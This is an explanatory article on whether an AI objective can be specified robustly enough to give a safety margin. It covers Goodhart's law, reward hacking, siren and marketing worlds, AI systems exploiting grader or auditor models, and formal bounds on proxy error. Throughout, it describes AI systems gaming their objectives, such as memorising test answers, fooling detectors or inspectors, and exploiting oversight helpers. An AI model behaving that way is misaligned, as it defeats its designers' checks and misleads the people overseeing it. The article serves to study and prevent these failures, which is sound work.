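# Can an objective be specified robustly enough to give a safety margin?

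## What a safety margin would mean for an objective

Designers use an objective to specify what an artificial intelligence (AI) system should achieve. The objective may be a formula that awards points, a set of tests that a program must pass, or a second AI model that grades the first one's answers. Training adjusts the system towards higher scores, or the system searches through possible actions for the one that scores best. An objective seldom captures everything its designers want, and AI safety researchers worry that a system which is very good at scoring high will find ways to do so that the designers don't want.

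Engineers allow for imperfect materials by building in a safety margin. A bridge with flaws can still be safe if it is much stronger than its traffic requires. It is an open question whether an objective can have a similar margin, so that a nearly right one is safe to use, and whether anyone could measure that margin before the system runs.

### Proxies, optimisers and Goodhart's law

Suppose a firm wants a payroll program that pays every employee the right amount. This is the *intended goal*, which is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The firm writes 200 test cases and asks for a program that passes them. The tests are a *specification*, an explicit statement of what the system should achieve. They are also a *proxy*, because they stand in for the intended goal and may differ from it.

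An AI system now writes many candidate programs, and the firm keeps the one that passes the most tests. Any process that searches for high-scoring options, including training, is an *optimiser*. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard it searches, so comparing ten million candidates applies far more pressure than comparing ten. The ten million may include a program that gets a perfect score by storing the 200 expected answers but gets everyone else's pay wrong. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

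The same thing happens without computers. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, describes a university department that uses its number of publications as a proxy for research success. At first the two rise together, but then the staff start publishing many variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote more generally in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. *Goodhart's law* is now the usual name for the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people or machines optimise the measure.

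Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms behind it:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise.
- Extremal: the search moves into territory where the old relationship no longer holds, as when the wind blows harder than an instrument can handle and the instrument reads too low.
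- Causal: someone acts on the measure and leaves the goal untouched, like a teacher who alters the grades.
- Adversarial: other people respond to the measure for reasons of their own. The standard story, possibly apocryphal, is of colonial India, where a reward for dead cobras led people to breed them.

The extremal kind is the biggest obstacle to a safety margin. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that it does not arise with typical options, but that optimising too hard leads away from them, often with little or no warning. Good behaviour under light optimisation may therefore reveal little about behaviour under heavier optimisation.

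### What an engineer's safety factor relies on

A rope is about the simplest case. *Factors of safety* (2025) divides a wire rope's strength, 103,400 pounds, by the weight hanging from it, so a load of 20,680 pounds would give a safety factor of five. Regulators set minimum safety factors. Under the US labour rule in CustomsMobile's *Proof tests—wire rope*, the tester pulls a sample of the rope until it breaks, and a running rope may normally carry at most a fifth of that breaking load. For ropes on the winding drums of mine hoists, the formula in eCFR's *Minimum rope strength*, part of the online code of US federal regulations, gives a minimum of about seven for a short rope, falling to four at 3,000 feet.

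Safety factors compensate for higher loads than foreseen, worse material than expected, an imperfect theory of how the thing fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error, according to the encyclopedia article *Safety Factors*. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, call them indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. So the lack of a probability of failure does not by itself rule out a safety factor for objectives.

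The method also requires that the engineer know the load, at least roughly, and that the load not be targeted at the weakest strand. A crate on a hook pulls the same way whichever wire has a flaw, and if one wire is weak, its neighbours take up the strain. The encyclopedia's list does not include a load that is always concentrated at the rope's thinnest point, wherever that is.

Designers can partly know the load on an objective. They can count how many candidates they compare, or measure how far training has moved a system from its starting point. They no longer know the load when they give the same objective to a more capable system, or when the system searches on its own after release and nobody counts the options it considers.

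The other condition fails completely, because an optimiser picks options that score high, and an error that inflates an option's score makes it more likely to be picked. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus normally distributed noise. If the goal and the noise vary equally and independently, and an option scores ten points above average, five of those points come from noise on average. They regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. In this model, a higher-scoring option is still better on average, but by less than the score suggests. Selection for error becomes dangerous when some errors are large enough to outweigh everything else about an option.

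Each way a system can fail needs its own safety calculation. A hanging rope has essentially one, as *Factors of safety* notes, but most engineered systems have several. Nobody has a complete list of the ways in which a payroll test, let alone a statement of what people value, can differ from what its writers meant.

### One bad plan in a thousand

An objective that is accurate on average can still lead an optimiser to a bad plan. For example, an optimiser might have 1,000 plans to choose from. The objective scores 999 of them correctly; their true values average 50, and the best is worth 100. The remaining plan is worth −100, but the objective scores it at 101, so the optimiser chooses it.

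Someone who picks a plan at random can expect a value of (999 × 50 − 100) / 1,000, or 49.85, compared with 50 if the bad plan did not exist. Someone who checks the objective on 100 random plans will miss the flaw nine times in ten, because the sample contains only a tenth of the plans. An optimiser that picks the highest-scoring of all 1,000 plans will choose the bad one every time, because it scores 101 and the best of the others scores 100.

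A specification is *correct* if it ranks the available options as the intended goal does. It is *apparently correct* if it has passed every check anyone ran. In this example, the designers finish their check with an apparently correct objective nine times in ten, and in those cases a correct objective would have given them the same results.

The word "robust" can mean three different things here, and people often use it without saying which they have in mind:

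- The average error on tested options is small. Averaged over all 1,000 plans, the objective is wrong by only 0.2 points, and on most samples of 100 it is not wrong at all.
- The error is small on every option. In the example the largest error, or *uniform error*, is 201 points. A small uniform error would be worth a great deal, since it caps the loss at twice its own size however hard the optimiser searches.
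- The particular optimiser in use can find no error worth exploiting. An optimiser that draws five plans at random and keeps the best will meet the flawed one in only 0.5% of cases.

Tests usually measure an objective's average error, while a guarantee against every optimiser comes from a bound on the error that holds for every option. A safety margin is less demanding than that guarantee because it covers only the optimiser in use. It holds for a stated amount of search and may stop holding with a stronger optimiser, even if the objective has not changed.

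### Weak, uniform and quantitative claims

Arguments about AI risk often conflate the claim that optimising a flawed objective eventually ends badly with the claim that it will end badly at the optimisation pressures people will apply. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) study an extreme form of the worry, which they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. It states that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, results in human extinction. They take no position on whether the law is true. In a related post, *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, Kovarik and Mattsson distinguish three versions of it, two of which differ in the order of their quantifiers.

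The *weak* version has the form "for every goal G there exists an amount of optimisation power O such that optimising G with power O leads to extinction". The *uniform* version reverses the order of the quantifiers: "there exists an amount of optimisation power O such that, for every goal G, optimising G with power O leads to extinction". Both exempt some goals, such as the trivial goal of shutting down immediately.

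For ropes, the weak version is that every rope has some weight that breaks it, and the uniform version is that some single weight breaks every rope. With finitely many ropes the two are equivalent, because a weight that breaks the strongest rope breaks them all. With an endless supply of ever stronger ropes, there may be no such weight.

A *quantitative* version is any claim that relates a goal specification, the optimisation power behind it, and how good or bad the outcome is. Kovarik and Mattsson want it to identify three thresholds for a given specification: where more optimisation becomes undesirable, where not optimising at all would have been better, and where the result is extinction.

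The thousand plans can illustrate this if the flawed plan stands for the catastrophe. Suppose the 999 correctly scored plans have values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the optimiser draws some number of plans at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Plans compared | Chance of picking the flawed plan | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50.05 | 49.85 |
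| 10 | 1% | 91.09 | 89.08 |
| 21 | 2.1% | 95.66 | 91.44 |
| 100 | 10% | 99.30 | 79.20 |
| 250 | 25% | 100.03 | 49.78 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 101.00 | −100.00 |

The score rises all the way down the table, but true value peaks at 21 plans. This is the *breaking point*, beyond which optimising the proxy further reduces true value. At 100 plans, true value is below its peak but still far above that of a random choice. At 250, the designers would have done slightly better to choose at random. Neth draws a related distinction between loss measured against the best available state and loss measured against the status quo. Disaster is possible from the start but certain only at 1,000 plans.

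A team that intended to compare ten plans would have a safety factor of about two. Making the flaw ten times rarer, at one plan in 10,000, would raise the breaking point, and so the safety factor, only a little more than threefold, from 21 plans to about 70. The severity of the flaw also matters. If the one bad plan in the original thousand had been worth −10,000, the best number of plans to compare would have been two. These calculations require knowing how common and how severe the flaw is, and a team that had only seen 100 checks pass would know neither.

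Neither the weak nor the uniform version could supply such a figure. In both, enough pressure brings ruin, which sets an upper bound on how much pressure an objective can bear. A safety margin requires a lower bound, a level of pressure up to which this particular objective will not fail. Even if we knew the universal danger level in the uniform version, we would not know how much sooner a particular objective fails. Similarly, Neth shows that, under certain conditions, maximising a proxy eventually lowers true value, but acknowledges that determining how soon requires further assumptions about how the search proceeds. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* offers an example of a quantitative result, relating the safe amount of optimisation to how often very large errors occur.

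The weak version is, for the same reason, compatible with no practical danger at all. The necessary optimisation power may be out of reach. Designers may choose goals that do not call for unlimited optimisation. Or they may be able to optimise until things start to get worse, repair the specification and carry on, without ever meeting a catastrophe on the way. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, the introduction to the series of posts, says openly that one can accept some form of the law and remain sceptical about AI risk. (The word "weak" has another use in this literature. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimising is merely useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful.)

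Getting the numbers is harder for extinction than for ropes. A rope tester finds the breaking load by destroying a piece of rope. Kovarik and colleagues argue that nobody should test the extinction hypothesis this way unless they are already confident that it is false, so they turn to theory. They find that a theoretical model would need a world in which an agent can take almost anything apart for resources, and in which "humans" and "harm" are not ready-made labels. For rigorous proofs, experts would also have to be able to work out near-optimal strategies in that world. Each requirement makes the model more complex, and they think the dynamics behind the risk may be invisible to current scientific methods. For lesser harms, researchers can still use the rope tester's method by deliberately over-optimising a small system's objective and recording where it breaks.

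## Arguments about whether a nearly correct objective is enough

Testing a superhuman system until it fails, as a rope tester does with rope, is too dangerous, so the debate about such systems relies largely on argument. Pessimists hold that a strong enough optimiser will turn even a small error in its objective into a disaster. Optimists reply that people get by with far from perfect values, and that a machine won't necessarily search for errors in its objective.

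### Goodhart's Curse

The pessimists' main argument begins with auctions. Suppose an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bidder is as likely to overestimate its value as to underestimate it. The highest bidder probably overestimated it. The same effect outside auctions is called the *optimiser's curse*. Someone who compares many options and picks the one with the highest estimated value tends to pick one they have overestimated.

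The curse is worst when some options are much harder to estimate than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an online encyclopedia entry, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is right on average, yet one of the bad actions will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten.

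Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI risk, coined the term *Goodhart's Curse* for the same effect when the estimate is an AI system's objective. A powerful optimiser tends to choose options that score much higher on the proxy than on the real goal, even if it has no ill will. A more powerful optimiser also searches more options and finds smaller loopholes, so an error that did no harm in one system may be disastrous in its successor.

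An optimiser can escape the optimiser's curse if its estimates are very precise, if the errors are so similar across options that they hardly affect the ranking, or if the best options are better than the rest by more than the uncertainty. It can also escape by marking down the doubtful estimates, if it has information about how unreliable each one is. Marking down is the standard statistical remedy, but it requires a further estimate of how doubtful each option is. If that estimate is badly wrong for some options, a wide search is likely to select one of them.

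A more ambitious proposal is to leave the AI system uncertain about its goal and let it learn the goal from people, but the designers must still define what it should learn. In Arbital's example, they define human values by reference to human brains. While the system knows little about brains, it treats a shout of "stop!" as useful evidence and stays cautious. Later it scans a brain in detail and works out that, under the definition, the best outcome is to feed everyone heroin. By then, people's shouts give it no new information. The definition was wrong from the start, but the system had known too little about brains to act on the error. More caution also creates problems, because a system that avoids everything doubtful might never act, and its programmers would be tempted to switch the caution off in cases that look safe.

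Arbital concedes that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse. Scott Garrabrant pointed out that it does little damage when the proxy and the goal are normally distributed and positively correlated, as in the simple model he and Manheim used. The curse seems to need a proxy with high peaks where the goal has none. For example, a system that maximises smiles might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces and produce no happiness. A system that maximises happiness, by contrast, would also produce more smiles than usual, though only a tiny fraction of the possible number.

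### Worlds that only look good

*Siren worlds* are a thought experiment about such peaks. In it, an evil superintelligent AI's only power is to design future worlds and show them to human inspectors, who may approve one for construction. The AI would design a world that appeals to the inspectors and hides its horrors where they don't look, which is possible because a whole world contains far more than any inspection can cover. Even without the AI, that design is still one of the possible worlds, so an automated search for the world that inspectors would rate highest could find it.

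A *marketing world* is one that is very good at impressing inspectors, whether or not it hides anything horrible. Happy people don't spend their days proving they are happy, so their world will get a lower rating than one that devotes everything to appearing happy. Adding another round of inspection changes which world gets the highest rating, but that world will still be one that excels at passing inspections.

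The danger depends on how rare these worlds are and how many worlds the search covers. Suppose one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren. A search of 10¹⁰⁵ random worlds would find 100,000 acceptable ones on average, and the chance that it includes even one siren is about 10⁻¹⁵. A search of 10¹²⁵ worlds would find 100,000 sirens on average. It would also find far more acceptable worlds, but it would pick a siren because the sirens look better.

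The safe range in this example is enormous only because the invented figures make sirens so much rarer than acceptable worlds. If sirens were only ten times rarer, no amount of search would reliably find an acceptable world while keeping the risk of a siren low. For example, a search of 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ worlds would find three acceptable ones on average, but would have a 26% chance of including a siren.

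The same reasoning applies to any flaw. If a fraction p of the options have the flaw and the optimiser draws n options independently, the chance of drawing at least one flawed option is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this chance depends almost entirely on the product pn.

| How common the flaw is | Options searched for a 1% chance of meeting it | Options searched for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 690 |
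| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 69,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100,000 | 6.9 million |

Making a flaw a hundred times rarer lets an optimiser search a hundred times as many options at the same risk. That is a real safety margin, but a search that doubled in size every year would use it up in less than seven years. The breaking point may move by less than a hundredfold, as it did with the thousand plans, because a given risk is worth taking only while more search still finds much better options.

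Real optimisers rarely draw their options at random. Training follows the slope of the score, which can lead directly to overrated options, and the danger is then greater than the formula implies. The danger is smaller than the formula implies if the optimiser stays close to familiar options and the objective's flaws are in unfamiliar ones.

The siren example suggests two ways to avoid choosing a siren. A search can stop at the first world that passes inspection instead of comparing them all. The chance that this world is a siren is only one in 10²⁰, however long the search takes. Designers can also limit the options. A set of 25 yes-or-no decisions leads to only 2²⁵, or about 34 million, futures, which is too few to include a siren by accident. This fails if one of the decisions is to hand control to a system that itself tries to impress inspectors. Both methods are forms of *mild optimisation*,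 which limits how hard a system searches.

### When improvements barely change the odds

Designers who cannot limit the search might still hope that each correction to the objective makes disaster noticeably less likely, but Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* argues against counting on this. In it, an investor asks a security expert to advise a company whose drones will buy and sell goods in poor countries. The head of the company sees no reason to think about security before a prototype works. The investor hopes that tactful advice could raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%.

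The expert replies that success often follows a logistic curve, on which effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against the drone project are 1,000,000 to 1 and good advice improves them fivefold, they are still 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success rounds to 0.0% both before and after. For a project that began at 15%, she thinks it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise that project's chance to 47%.

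The shape of the curve is clearest in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Moving up one unit always multiplies the odds by about 2.7. At the far left, a step from −7 to −6 raises the chance of success from 0.09% to 0.25%. In the middle, a step from −0.5 to 0.5 raises it from 38% to 62%. At the far right, a step from 6 to 7 cuts the chance of failure from 0.25% to 0.09%, which would matter a great deal if failure were catastrophic.

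This arithmetic doesn't show where a particular project stands. The expert places the drone company at the far left because its leader reacts sceptically to the idea that something might go wrong. She admits that she is judging quickly and has never met him. She also suggests that any complex system under strong optimisation pressure may need the same rare kind of caution, but gives no figures for such systems.

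Locating a project on the curve requires knowing either how often similar projects have succeeded, or everything that has to go right and how likely each part is. There is no record of similar projects for an objective meant to guide a system more capable than any before it. To see why the second approach requires knowing about every part, suppose a project has 20 independent requirements, each with a 90% chance of being met. Its overall chance of success is 12%. Raising one requirement to 99% brings the total to only 13%, while raising all 20 brings it to 82%. A team that repairs one weakness cannot tell how much it has gained without knowing about the other 19 requirements.

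Another dispute is whether success is all or nothing. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's dialogue, a former fraud-prevention consultant objects that banks knowingly tolerate imperfect security. Fraud costs them a tiny share of their budget, and losses would have to be a hundred times larger to ruin them. The expert in the dialogue accepts part of this, saying that fixing bugs as they appear may be the best use of limited resources for software that handles nothing valuable. Where harm comes in small amounts that people can see and repair, a nearly secure system is nearly as good as a secure one. The pessimists' case is strongest where people could not recover from the first serious failure.

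### Objectives that might not break at all

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), thinks Goodhart's law can be escaped entirely. *Why Agent Foundations?*, his account of why the field needs better mathematical definitions, includes an old story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners first rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it made tiny, useless ones. They then switched to total weight, and it made nails like lumps of steel. The second target was no better than the first, because neither captured what makes a nail useful.

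His contrasting example is a secure electronic device that leaks radio signals. The designers first ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the device's secrets. An eavesdropper can still learn something about them, because correlation detects only linear relationships. Suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device leaks its square. The correlation is exactly zero, but anyone who picks up a 0 knows the secret is 0.

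The designers could instead require zero *mutual information*, a measure of how much one signal reveals about another by any method. If they achieve this, an eavesdropper can learn nothing from the radio signal. Wentworth calls this kind of definition a *True Name*, meaning a mathematical definition that keeps working under heavy optimisation. An objective with a True Name would not fail at any level of optimisation, so it would not need a safety margin.

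Critics object that nobody can achieve exactly zero mutual information in a physical device, or confirm it from a finite number of measurements. For example, two independent fair coins, each flipped three times, may both land heads, heads, tails, and the sample would then suggest a strong link between them.

Defenders reply that engineers always work with tolerances. Behind a thick enough lead wall, the leak is too weak to matter, and engineers can work this out from their knowledge of the device, not just from samples. An approximation also does little harm if its uniform error is small. This comes close to an engineer's safety factor. The True Name identifies the quantity to keep small, and a thicker wall provides the reserve.

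The reserve covers only the leaks the engineers know about. In a story in Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a builder correctly proves that a machine guarding a password can only ever reply "Yep" or "Nope", but the proof does not cover how long the machine takes to reply. A cryptographer points out that the machine checks a guess one character at a time, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. By timing many guesses, an attacker can work out the password letter by letter.

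Wentworth does not claim to have a True Name for human values and allows that there may not be one. Researchers might find one for something easier, such as a reliable way of pointing to human values or of making a system accept correction. He also concedes that people sometimes succeed without the mathematics. Competition and reputation gave us good nails, and an unbreakable cipher, the one-time pad, was in use before anyone could prove it secure. But people also repeatedly got markets and ciphers badly wrong, and without a proof they could not tell sound designs from flawed ones in advance.

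### Whether a system attacks its own objective

An AI system, unlike an eavesdropper, is supposed to work for its designers, so it is not obvious that its objective needs to withstand an attack. Pessimists, in Arbital and elsewhere, reply that a search for high-scoring options can exploit flaws in the objective as an attacker would. Designers who expect an objective to produce a certain result are claiming that no other available option scores higher. This puts them in the position of a cryptographer, whose cipher must hold against every attack opponents can think of, rather than an engineer, who needs only one bridge design that stands up. Flaws can be exploited even if nobody means the designers harm, just as players can discover that a fantasy game's rules let them brew a bomb from bread and garlic without having anything against the person who wrote the rules.

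In one common design for an AI agent, one part predicts where each action will lead, another suggests promising actions, and a third scores the predicted outcomes. The agent predicts the results of many sequences of actions and carries out the sequence with the highest score. If the scorer mistakenly gives some strange outcome a very high score, the agent is likely to find that outcome.

Optimists object that this is true of only one kind of design. People's values have errors too, and people usually manage not to seek them out. If a genie offered an alignment researcher a book written to convince her, as strongly as possible, that it contained the solution to alignment, the book would probably convince her whether or not it did. Knowing this, she could choose not to read it. Similarly, a kind man who turns violent in one particular holiday home can stay away if he knows this about himself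 beforehand. Optimists think an AI system could avoid its own weak spots in the same way. If it cared about diamonds rather than its diamond detector's reading, it would regard a plan that merely fools the detector as a mistake.

Pessimists doubt that this removes the need for accuracy. A system with slightly wrong values might carefully avoid fooling itself and still compete with people for resources to pursue the wrong thing. It would also have to recognise its errors, and it could misjudge them. Optimists answer that values need not be perfect, since few people would expect disaster from an AI with the values of a decent person. The two sides then disagree about how far a system's values can depart from a decent person's before it stops avoiding its own mistakes, and neither has a figure for that.

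Optimists about nearly correct objectives cited ChatGPT as early evidence. Users could trick it into misbehaving, but it did not look for inputs that would make it misbehave. This example, from early 2023, is weaker evidence about systems that plan and act over many steps, because a chatbot that only answers questions has little chance to seek out such inputs.

Another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, accepted in the discussion below the Arbital entry that designers should expect maximisers to maximise very well, but he questioned whether this danger deserves priority. He pointed out that safety schemes can also fail because they make AI a hundred times as expensive to run, or because they work only if the technology develops in an unlikely way. He preferred to look for workable schemes first and subject them to the strictest scrutiny later. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky argued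 that designers who have removed the differences they noticed between proxy and goal do not yet know which ones are left. He said they should write down why the remaining difference is narrow enough that heavy optimisation of the proxy will do nearly as well as optimising the goal itself.

The pressure on an objective also depends on how designers use it. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI point out that most alignment plans involve a *helper*, a second model that trains or checks the main system. They subjectively rated how much ability and incentive the main system would have to exploit the helper's mistakes.

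| How designers use the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It scores the main system's outputs during training | Medium | High | High |
| It assists human judges who give feedback during training | Medium | High | High |
| It helps the main system imitate human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| It imitates people and tackles harder problems by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
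| It audits the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

When the helper scores outputs, training directly rewards the main system for finding outputs that the helper overrates. Imitation creates much less pressure to exploit the helper's errors, because the main system only has to match its examples, and its usual failure is copying them too closely. But imitation is limited to around human ability. A model that consults copies of itself can exceed that level, and it has an incentive to avoid questions that would make the copies fail. However, it also has good information about their weaknesses, and one bad answer could spread to all the answers that depend on it.

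In principle, an auditing helper gives the main system no training signal. In practice, it puts some optimization pressure on that system, because developers abandon or adjust training runs that fail an audit.

The FAR.AI researchers expected helpers to make plenty of exploitable mistakes. They had trained an opponent against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games. They had chosen Go because they thought Go programs would be unusually hard to exploit.

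Image recognition is one of the few areas where researchers can state a margin as a number. Some classifiers are guaranteed to give the same answer when an image is changed by less than a certain amount. According to the FAR.AI analysis, one leading method guarantees correct answers on 77.8% of a standard set of images when the changes are very small, and on 54.6% when they are three times as large, which is still too small for people to see. The guarantee does not cover other kinds of change, such as rotating the image or adding a patch to it.

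As of March 2023, the researchers estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that someone would solve it later, and a 35% chance that no one ever would. They counted the problem as solved if nobody could exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe in practice, even if smaller errors remained.

### How the margin shrinks as capability grows

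Pessimists still need to explain why the highest-scoring option would be bad, since it could be decent even if it isn't the best. If higher scores are unrelated to true value among options that already score well, then picking the highest-scoring one is no worse on average than picking one of them at random. The usual explanation is that resources are limited.

Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which several features of the world, such as happiness and beauty, compete for limited resources, and the proxy leaves out at least one of them. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because otherwise the optimiser could increase the proxy by moving resources from an omitted feature to an included one. This happens however few features are omitted, so a proxy that covers 99 features out of 100 still drives the last one to its lowest level.

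The harm depends on where the world starts and how far the omitted feature can fall. In Neth's example, true value is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy is happiness alone. Neither can go below zero, and the limit on resources is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, where x is happiness and y is beauty. The best possible total is 6.64. Maximising happiness alone gives a total of 4.25, with no beauty. A world that starts with 3 of each therefore loses 1.75, while a world that starts with 2 of each gains 0.25.

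A lower limit on the omitted feature would therefore act as a safety margin. If beauty could not fall below 2, the world that started with 3 of each would end with the same total of 6 it began with. If beauty could fall to −5, the total would end at about −0.7.

Neth finds Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm inadequate. It shows only that optimisation would be harmful if the omitted features could fall far enough, and it excludes any measure of value with a lower bound. He proposes a condition he calls *Actual Balance*, which holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and any world where it fell to that minimum would be worse than today's. If so, maximising the proxy must eventually be worse than doing nothing. Neth finds this condition plausible, but designers could check it for a particular objective only if they knew which features they had left out.

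Neth also doubts that the obvious remedies solve the problem. Continually revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time would require designers to measure everything, and they use proxies because they can't. He considers it sensible in public policy to stop optimizing as soon as things get worse, but the damage may be slow to appear or may look like the result of something else.

Someone who accepts the theorem can still reject one of its assumptions, that the optimiser can trade any feature for any other. In practice, many valuable features occur together. For example, a content recommendation system might have an objective that covers advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being. A weak optimiser may be unable to raise engagement without also keeping the community in reasonable shape, while a more capable one may find a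 way. The more of these features the objective covers, the more capable a system has to be to get them without the rest.

If this is right, each level of capability has a margin of error within which a proxy gives roughly the right result, and that margin narrows as systems become more capable. But more capable systems may also be better at learning what people want. Safety then depends on whether the proxy's error shrinks fast enough to stay within the margin.

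Steady improvements to the objective may not stop the risk from rising. Suppose each new generation of AI searches ten times as many options as the last, while designers make flaws in the objective five times rarer. If the options are drawn independently and the first generation has a 0.1% chance of encountering a flaw, the chance ten generations later is 64%, even though flaws are almost ten million times rarer. If flaws became ten times rarer each generation, the risk would stay at 0.1%.

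Nobody knows the real rates, and the argument about the race does not specify how to measure the error in an objective, so it gives no width for the margin at any level of capability. Markets might provide some evidence. Makers of air conditioners compete for profits and good reviews, which are proxies for what buyers want. If the best-selling models are very different from what well-informed buyers would choose, then even an optimiser as limited as a market has exceeded the margin. Some critics put the burden of proof on the optimists, arguing that there are more ways for an objective to fall outside the margin than inside it. Others object that the original theorem assumes trade-offs from the start, while in the real world one can sometimes improve everything at once.

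Formal work supports parts of both positions. A theorem in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) suggests that any nontrivial error in an objective will leave some catastrophic set of values compatible with it. A second, milder theorem suggests that more error is acceptable if people would regard more states of the world as perfect. The main result of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is that a sufficiently capable system that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. If capability is limited tightly enough, however, there is always some proxy that improves on present performance, even if it contains only a little information, though designers would still have to find it.

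## Mathematical results on how much error an objective can carry

Mathematical models sometimes give an exact limit on how much error an objective can carry, and the most reassuring of these results is also the easiest to prove.

### A bound that holds for every optimiser

Suppose a proxy is never wrong by more than e points, on any option at all. Someone who picks the option with the highest proxy score then loses at most 2e points of true value compared with the best option available. The proof takes three lines:

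- The chosen option's true value is at least its score minus e.
- Its score is at least as high as the score of the truly best option, or the optimiser would have picked that one.
- The truly best option's score is at least its true value minus e.

If an objective scores options from 0 to 100 and is never off by more than 3 points, the option an optimiser picks is at most 6 points worse than the best one. The worst case is a tie, where an option worth 56 and an option worth 50 both score 53 and the optimiser picks the one worth 50. The bound does not depend on how many options there are or how hard the optimiser searches.

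The same proof gives a slightly sharper bound. The loss is at most the amount by which the proxy overrates the chosen option, plus the amount by which it underrates the best one. If a proxy never overrates anything by more than 1 point and underrates the best option by 5, the loss is at most 6 points, even if the proxy underrates many other options by thousands. Designers can therefore usually score strange options too low without losing much, although overrating even one of them can lead to a disastrous choice.

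Wentworth concludes that Goodhart problems arise because a proxy fails to generalise, not because it is approximate. A proxy that is slightly wrong everywhere does little harm, but one that is accurate on familiar options and wildly wrong elsewhere is dangerous. For example, weight may be a fair guide to a nail's usefulness while all nails have an ordinary shape, but it is no guide to the usefulness of a lump of steel. If the proxy is accurate to within e only in some region, the bound holds only for an optimiser that stays there.

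A small average error gives no such protection, as the example with one bad plan in a thousand showed. Larger sets of options make the problem worse. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 words, so we can infer almost nothing about any particular string from an average over all of them. To get a uniform bound, designers must either check every option or know something about the proxy that rules out large errors.

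### Proxies that never conflict with the goal

Another approach is to ignore the size of the error and require only that doing better on the proxy never means doing worse on the true goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) formalizes this condition for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its *return* is the expected total reward from following it.

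A pair of reward functions is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the return under one function and lower it under the other. If no such switch exists, the pair is *unhackable*. However far an unhackable proxy is optimized within the set, raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

Skalse and colleagues prove that leaving a few terms out of the true reward, or ignoring fine distinctions between similar outcomes, usually fails to produce an unhackable proxy. Their strongest result concerns the set of all *stochastic* policies, which may choose actions at random with any probabilities. Over that set, two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives an optimiser no basis for choosing between policies.

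A proxy reward can rank actions correctly and still give a higher return to the worse of two policies. Suppose three actions have true rewards of 10, 6 and 0, and the proxy gives them 10, 5 and 0. A policy that takes the best action 55% of the time and the worst one 45% of the time has a return of 5.5 under both functions. Switching to it from always taking the middle action raises the proxy return from 5 to 5.5 but lowers the true return from 6 to 5.5.

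The general reason is that a policy's return is linear in how often it takes each action in each situation. The return is the sum, over all situations and actions, of that frequency multiplied by the reward. Because a policy can choose actions at random, an optimiser can adjust these frequencies by small amounts. Each reward function corresponds to an arrow pointing in the direction in which its return rises fastest. If the arrows for two reward functions point in different directions, some change in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other.

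Yet the proxy in the example is good. An optimiser that maximises it will take the truly best action, and because the proxy's largest error is 1, maximising it could not have lost more than 2 anyway. A pair is hackable if it permits any harmful switch, even if the harm is small or an optimiser would never make the switch. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls unhackability clearly too restrictive for a similar reason. It argues that a better definition should separate reasonable proxies from reward functions unrelated to the goal, and should set a threshold of true reward below which the result counts as hacking. A safety margin also needs such a threshold.

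Unhackable pairs are easier to find when the system has fewer policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that non-trivial unhackable pairs exist for any finite set of policies. If the system in the example had to pick one action outright, the proxy would be unhackable. A cruder proxy that gave the two better actions one point each and the worst none would also be unhackable, since it scores two actions equally without reversing the order of any.

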